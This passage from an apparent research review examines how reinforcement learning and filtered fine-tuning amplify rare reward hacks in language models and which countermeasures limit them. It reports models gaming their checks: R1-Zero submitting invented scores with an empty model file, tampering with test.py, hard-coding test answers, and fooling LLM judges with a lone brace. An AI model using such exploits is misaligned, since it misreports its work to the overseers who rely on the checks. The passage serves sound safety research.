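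V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks. In one task, R1-Zero was supposed to train a classifier, but it read the script that would check its submission and noticed that the script never loaded the trained model. It then submitted invented scores with an empty model file. On harder versions of the tasks, where the same shortcuts were available but honest work took longer, the rates rose to 3.9% for V3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero.

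Thaman calls this comparison observational because the two models differ in their whole post-training, not only in their use of reinforcement learning. The comparison also uses finished models, so it can't show how often R1-Zero's base model would have cheated or whether training rewarded these particular shortcuts. The direct evidence for amplification comes from runs with a known loophole, such as the GRPO-only runs by Khalifa and colleagues.

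### Exploits planted at a known rate

The study that comes closest to testing rarity used only GRPO. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with another language model as the verifier. Such verifiers sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never wrote such answers by itself, and only 19 of 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the 14 types studied.

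Lyu and colleagues therefore planted the exploits. They fine-tuned the model on 2,000 examples, mostly its own correct answers, with each type of worthless answer making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data. Each type then appeared in the model's answers at roughly the same rate as in the data, so a type that made up 4% of the examples appeared in about 4% of the answers. Then they ran GRPO for 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step. The table shows how often a type took off, meaning that its rate of successful use rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there at the next check. Each case is one type in one run.

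| Share of the fine-tuning data | Cases in which the exploit took off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 42 |
| 0.3% | 0 of 112 |
| 1.2% | 2 of 112 |
| 4.0% | 7 of 112 |

The counts are low partly because some judges were hard to fool and one takeover usually crowds out the other types. The trend across doses also narrowly misses statistical significance. The expected number of rewarded copies per step, which Lyu and colleagues call *exposure*, predicted the outcome much better. Exposure is the number of rollouts times the probability of the exploit times the probability that the judge accepts it. In all 12 main runs in which an exploit took off, the first to do so had the highest exposure.

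No exploit in these runs took off while appearing in fewer than 1.92 rollouts per step, or 0.75% of the total. Those that took off had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. An exploit that succeeds once in a thousand rollouts would earn only about 77 in the whole run. This suggests that GRPO can run for a long time without amplifying a very rare exploit, but a longer run might still have amplified it, so 0.75% is not a general safety limit.

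Exploits took over only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, exploits stayed about as frequent as before, even with up to 9.4 rewarded copies per step. A rewarded exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on a hard problem as on an easy one, because fewer other answers in its group had passed.

### Why a rarer exploit can still win

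At the start of these runs, honest successes outnumbered successful exploits. In the single-prompt model from earlier, whichever success is rarer should fall further behind, yet here the exploits won. The theory in Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, shows how that can happen when one model learns many prompts. Let q be the share of exploits among all accepted rollouts. Under policy gradient with very small steps, q grows exactly when

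(g_exploit − g_honest) · (g_honest − g_rejected) + q · |g_exploit − g_honest|² > 0

where the three g's are the average gradients of exploits, honest successes and rejected rollouts over all prompts. The second term is tiny while the exploit is rare. The first is positive if the update that favours honest work over failures happens to help exploits even more, and then even a very rare exploit gains ground.

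The single-prompt model is a special case. With a separate score for each answer, the left side equals 2q − 1, so the exploit gains only if it already accounts for more than half of the successes. Real models share parameters across prompts. If success is rare overall and the two kinds of success have unrelated gradients, the condition becomes approximately

q > |g_honest|² / (|g_honest|² + |g_exploit|²)

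If the gradients are equally long, the threshold is again one half. But the transfer between problems described earlier can make the exploit's average gradient longer. If it is three times as long, the exploit starts gaining once it makes up just a tenth of the successes. This would explain the takeovers that Lyu and colleagues saw, although they did not measure the gradients.

### The missing experiment

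No published experiment appears to plant one exploit at a known low probability and then train copies of the same model with filtered fine-tuning and with policy gradient. Lyu and colleagues already have most of what such an experiment needs. Their experiments took about 242 GPU hours in total, so adding filtered fine-tuning runs would not require much compute.

Rough estimates from their setup suggest that filtering amplifies a very rare exploit more than GRPO does, but a moderately rare one less. If an exploit had a success rate of 0.1% on hard problems that the model solves honestly 16.6% of the time, a filter that pooled all the successes from 76,800 rollouts would collect about 77 exploits and 12,700 honest solutions. A model that fitted this data exactly would cheat in 0.6% of its answers, six times as often as before, while GRPO would probably have changed little with the same number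 of rollouts. If the exploit started at 4%, filtering would raise it to about 19%, but under GRPO it could come to appear in almost every answer. These estimates assume that a model fine-tuned on filtered data reproduces the proportion of exploits in that data. This was roughly true when Lyu and colleagues planted their exploits, but it could fail over many passes.

A proper test would start the exploit at several probabilities, from perhaps 0.01% to 5%, and keep the exploit text and the honest success rate the same at each. Otherwise, a difference between a rare exploit and a common one could come from how easy each is to learn. The test would also need at least two versions of filtered fine-tuning, one that pools all successes and one that averages them within each prompt, because these weight a rare success very differently. Both versions would have to run for one round and for several,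 with the same total number of rollouts as GRPO. The lowest probabilities would need many random seeds, because the outcome there may depend on whether the first few samples include the exploit.

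## Ways to limit what one rare sample can do

The simplest protection is to close the loophole. In Countdown-Code, that means making test.py read-only, which Khalifa and colleagues also recommend for real pipelines. A trainer who doesn't know where the loophole is, or can't close it, can instead tighten the filter, give rare successes less weight, or change what the model learns from them.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

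Zhang's method, Verified Self-Improvement, is ordinary rejection sampling with a stricter filter. A solution to a school-level word problem must reach the right answer and also pass three automatic checks:

- A program recomputes every arithmetic step it can read, and at least 80% of them must be right.
- A named quantity must not take a very different value several steps later without explanation.
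- Counts must not be negative, and numbers of people or objects must be whole.

Zhang trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking for five rounds with eight solutions per problem in each round. The model started at 80.5% accuracy.

| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% |
| Correct answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% |
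| Correct answer and sound steps | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% |

The stricter filter was slightly behind after one round but took the lead in later rounds. This fits Zhang's explanation that flawed reasoning accumulates when a model keeps training on its own answers that were correct only by luck.

The checks take about ten minutes of processor time per round, but they can let bad solutions through. A solution with no readable arithmetic passes the first check automatically, as about a fifth of the correct-answer solutions in round 1 did. The 80% threshold also admits a solution with one wrong step in five. If fewer than 500 solutions pass, the threshold drops to 50%, so the filter can become most lenient when the model is weakest. Code would need different checks.

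Models can learn to exploit gaps like these during training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models learned to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. One incomplete verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. Under policy gradient, the model learned to add unnecessary features, citing eight in one case where three determined the decision.

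A stricter filter also rejects more honest solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that extra tests on 257 problems cut the average share of wrong programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11%. The share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%, and on 20 problems it fell by more than 50 percentage points. Losing some correct programs to remove more wrong ones is often worthwhile in a filtered pipeline, since Zhou and colleagues found that hiding correct programs did no harm when others could take their place. But if a problem has only one honest success and the filter rejects it, no other correct program is available to replace it.

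### Auditing the kept set

Filtered fine-tuning has a clear safety advantage because the trainer can inspect the whole dataset before the model learns anything from it. To test how much this helps, Khalifa and colleagues removed every exploit from the solutions they had collected from o4-mini, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest, and then ran the same GRPO training as before. Cheating stayed near zero throughout, and the final model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any countermeasure they tried.

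The audit needed an exact test of correctness, but only had to run it once on each of the 15,599 solutions. The GRPO run that followed generated at least 120,000 rollouts. To keep exploits out of training, a checker would have to judge each batch before the next update. Expert iteration loses part of the advantage of a one-time audit, because every round produces a new dataset to check.

Countdown-Code makes auditing easy because a short program can detect every exploit. If people have to read the examples instead, random sampling is a slow way to find rare exploits. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need to read about 250 examples if exploits make up 1.2% of the data, and about 3,000 if they make up 0.1%.

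Auditing is more efficient if it starts with the prompts that the model hardly ever passed. The earlier example had 1,000 easy and 1,000 unsolvable prompts, with 64 rollouts each, an exploit rate of 0.001 and one example kept per solved prompt. The kept set has about 1,062 examples, of which about 64 are exploits. About 60 examples come from prompts with exactly one success, and practically all of them are exploits. In real data, this group would also include honest solutions to hard problems, but it would still be the best place for an auditor to look. The trainer only has to record how many attempts failed on each prompt, which a filter normally discards.

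Language models can do some of the reading, but the comparison by Rao and colleagues showed that they can miss many false answers that human experts catch.

### Honest answers that still teach cheating

Removing every visible exploit may not be enough if the accepted answers come from a model encouraged to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with test cases in the prompt, one of which was wrong. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one. The model wrote such code 28% of the time.

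The researchers then selected 146 honest solutions. They used a language model as a judge and checked many of the solutions by hand, finding two or three exploits that the judge had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions in two ways. When they kept the original system prompt, the model cheated less than before. When they removed the encouragement to cheat from the training prompt, it cheated significantly more on new problems of the same kind.

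The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. In half of the kept solutions, the model mentioned the test cases in its reasoning. In 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. In some, it considered a workaround before choosing the correct approach. Training on these examples under a neutral prompt probably taught the model to think about the tests without being asked. Nobody repeated the experiment with the reasoning removed, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

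The data also made GPT-4o cheat more, so the effect can't be due entirely to hidden traces of the cheating prompt that only the same model could pick up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the data than before, but still more than when the training prompt kept the encouragement to cheat.

According to the study, training on honest solutions under the changed prompt produced nearly as much cheating as normal training on exploits alone. The normal training kept the prompt that asked for exploits, so the model could learn to cheat only when asked, which makes the result less alarming.

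The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they do not think the effect explains why leading models cheat today. The result is fairly reassuring for ordinary rejection sampling, because filtering worked when the prompt was the same in sampling and training, as it usually is. The risk applies to pipelines that change the prompt between sampling and training, as STaR does when it removes a hint.

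### Giving rare successes less weight

Since rare successes are more often false, a trainer could drop every prompt that the model passed only once in many attempts, but this would also discard some honest solutions to hard prompts. In the auditing example, the rule would remove about 60 of the 64 exploits. If the dataset also had 1,000 hard prompts with no exploit and an honest success rate of 0.001, about 60 of them would have a single success, and the rule would remove those solutions too.

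Much of a model's new ability comes from such solutions. In Chaudhry's experiment, hard problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain on mixed prompts. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) tested GRPO on formal proofs in Lean, where a proof checker rules out false positives. GRPO improved the model's results when the model had up to 16 attempts per theorem. With hundreds of attempts, the trained model did worse than the original, because GRPO had rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs.

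One modified version of GRPO cuts the reward of the more likely correct proofs in each group by up to 25% and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the original model. In one pass over 9,600 theorems, the untrained model proved 7,707, ordinary GRPO 7,860 and the modified version 8,023. Taking two updates per batch instead of one, without changing the reward, resulted in 8,008 proved theorems. The first update pushes the common proofs towards their clipping limit, so more of the second update goes to the rare ones. Taking fewer updates per batch would therefore restrain a rare exploit, but also rare correct proofs.

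MaxRL's gains also came from giving rare successes more weight. *F-GRPO* (2026) reports that another reweighting method, using 8 rollouts per prompt, matched the pass@256 that ordinary GRPO reached with 32 rollouts.

A rule that looks only at frequency can't distinguish a rare honest success from a rare exploit. Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result for policy gradient. Even with the complete training record (every prompt, answer, reward, probability and gradient), a monitor that has no other information about correctness can't guarantee the right verdict on any accepted answer. The verifier gives an accepted answer the same reward whether it is honest or an exploit, so the record looks the same in both cases. The same argument applies to filtering, where the trainer also has only the verifier's decision. A person who reads the answer and knows that editing test.py is cheating supplies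 the missing information.

#### Weighting by the model's own probability

Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability, which weakens the training signal for unlikely decisions such as opening test.py. A stricter version leaves unlikely tokens out of the loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared both with ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed mathematics dataset. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy was 22.7% with ordinary fine-tuning, 36.5% with probability weighting and 38.2% with the stricter version, which excluded tokens with a probability below 0.2.

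Skipping low-probability tokens during training should be a strong defence against a rare exploit that begins with one unlikely choice. If the model opens test.py with probability 0.001, training never reinforces that choice. The model may still learn to write the rest of the tampering, but it would rarely open the file. Li and colleagues did not test this on exploits.

The benefit depends on what the model already knows. Before training, the model gave the tokens of the mathematics solutions an average probability of about 0.8. On medical questions, where the average was about 0.5, the methods performed about equally well. On puzzles made of unfamiliar text art, where the average was about 0.01, ordinary fine-tuning did better, because a model can't learn something really new if the trainer discounts everything the model gives a low probability.

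Probability weighting also favours whatever is already common. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that this weighting quickly concentrates nearly all the probability on the top-ranked token.

#### Making fewer attempts

A trainer can also stop sampling sooner. With an exploit rate of 0.001, two attempts at an unsolvable problem produce an exploit 0.2% of the time. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a pipeline that gives each problem 2 attempts, then 10 more if those fail, then another 100 if those fail too. At the same exploit rate, all 112 attempts together produce at least one exploit 10.6% of the time.

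In Rao and colleagues' experiments with clean labels, cutting attempts per problem from 16 to two changed accuracy little. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average went from 20.7% to 21.7%, and Qwen3-4B's went from 57.8% to 56.7%. Two attempts took about a fifth of the processing time. But in the runs with corrupted labels described earlier, accuracy fell with two attempts per problem, probably because they yielded too little data.

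In Rao and colleagues' method, PACE, the model rewrites failed attempts. These rewrites can merely work backwards from the answer, so the researchers delete the final answer and check that the model reaches it again from the remaining steps. Without this check, accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%. However, PACE doesn't carry over easily to filtered fine-tuning. When they trained on the corrected solutions alone, without contrasting them with the failed ones, accuracy was 11.0%, compared with 17.9% for the untrained model.

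### Prohibitions and penalties

If exploits have already entered the fine-tuning data, the trainer can still try to stop the next stage from amplifying them. Khalifa and colleagues tested several ways to do this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which ended up cheating on 96% of problems when none was used. The last row shows the audit for comparison.

| Countermeasure | Cheating | Problems solved honestly |
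|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks the model not to edit test.py | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Stricter prompt forbids any trick | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for a detected exploit | below 20% | recovered and kept rising |
| Prompt describes the exploit during training only | almost none once the description is gone | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Exploits removed before fine-tuning | near zero | about 78% |

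The prohibitions reduced cheating fastest, but at a high price. With the stricter one, the model stopped solving the arithmetic as well.

Penalties worked better, and larger ones had a stronger effect. An exploit that would have earned a reward of 1 earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 instead. Penalties also reduced cheating on other tasks. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The trainer has to check every rollout for tampering, which in this environment only requires comparing the files.

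Under GRPO, these partial penalties have no effect on problems that the model can't solve. If one rollout in a group of eight is an exploit with a reward of 0.25 and the other seven fail with a reward of 0, the exploit's advantage is √7, the same as with a reward of 1, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The penalty matters only when the group also contains an honest success. Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, since a penalised exploit still scores higher than failures. A pass-or-fail filter avoids it by discarding every exploit that the detector finds.

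Moya and colleagues show that checking only some of the rollouts can also help. They trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint that got only those two right. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and corrected each update to make the exploits they found less likely. This raised correctness to 95.2%, compared with 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer. But exploits made up 30% of the model's initial training examples, so the audits found many. If an exploit were rare, auditing a quarter of the answers would miss three out of four copies of it.

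### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting*, the countermeasure in the table's fourth row, means telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, or even asking for it, and dropping this instruction when the model is in use. The aim is for the model to learn to cheat when asked, rather than in general.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on programs that passed a visible test by hard-coding its answer. Some training prompts, called inoculation prompts, asked for code that works only on the given test. Models trained with these prompts cheated less under a normal prompt than models trained on the same programs without the request. Even when every training example was an exploit, two of the four inoculation prompts produced a model that solved more problems correctly than the original model, probably because it still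 learned to follow the format and write valid code.

Inoculation may work partly because a request to cheat makes the exploit more likely, so training on it changes the model less. In the softmax model, an example has a smaller effect the more likely it already is. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which elicited more bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it. But inoculation also worked on Qwen-2-7B, which ignored all of the requests to cheat before training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

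The method is useful for a kept set with a few unknown exploits because nobody needs to find them. The trainer can add the instruction to every example, and Wichers and colleagues saw no significant loss of performance when they did this with clean data. However, their contaminated coding datasets were 50% or 100% exploits, so it is unclear how well the method protects when the share is 1%.

Filtered fine-tuning also suits inoculation better than the GRPO setup that Khalifa and colleagues used. Their prompt described the loophole during rollouts, so the model cheated nearly 100% of the time in training and got little practice at arithmetic. A filtered pipeline can sample under the normal prompt and add the inoculation instruction just before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues propose the same separation for reinforcement learning. Azarbal's related method, recontextualization, samples under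 a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains under one that tolerates it. The perfect-labels study changed the prompt in the opposite direction, which caused problems.

Inoculation requires the trainer to know the exploit well enough to describe it, and small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens with longer training. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request.

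The protection may also fail under some prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on insecure code with an inoculation prompt that called the model a malicious assistant. The model still gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, some of them harmless, so a test that uses only the standard prompt can miss the problem.
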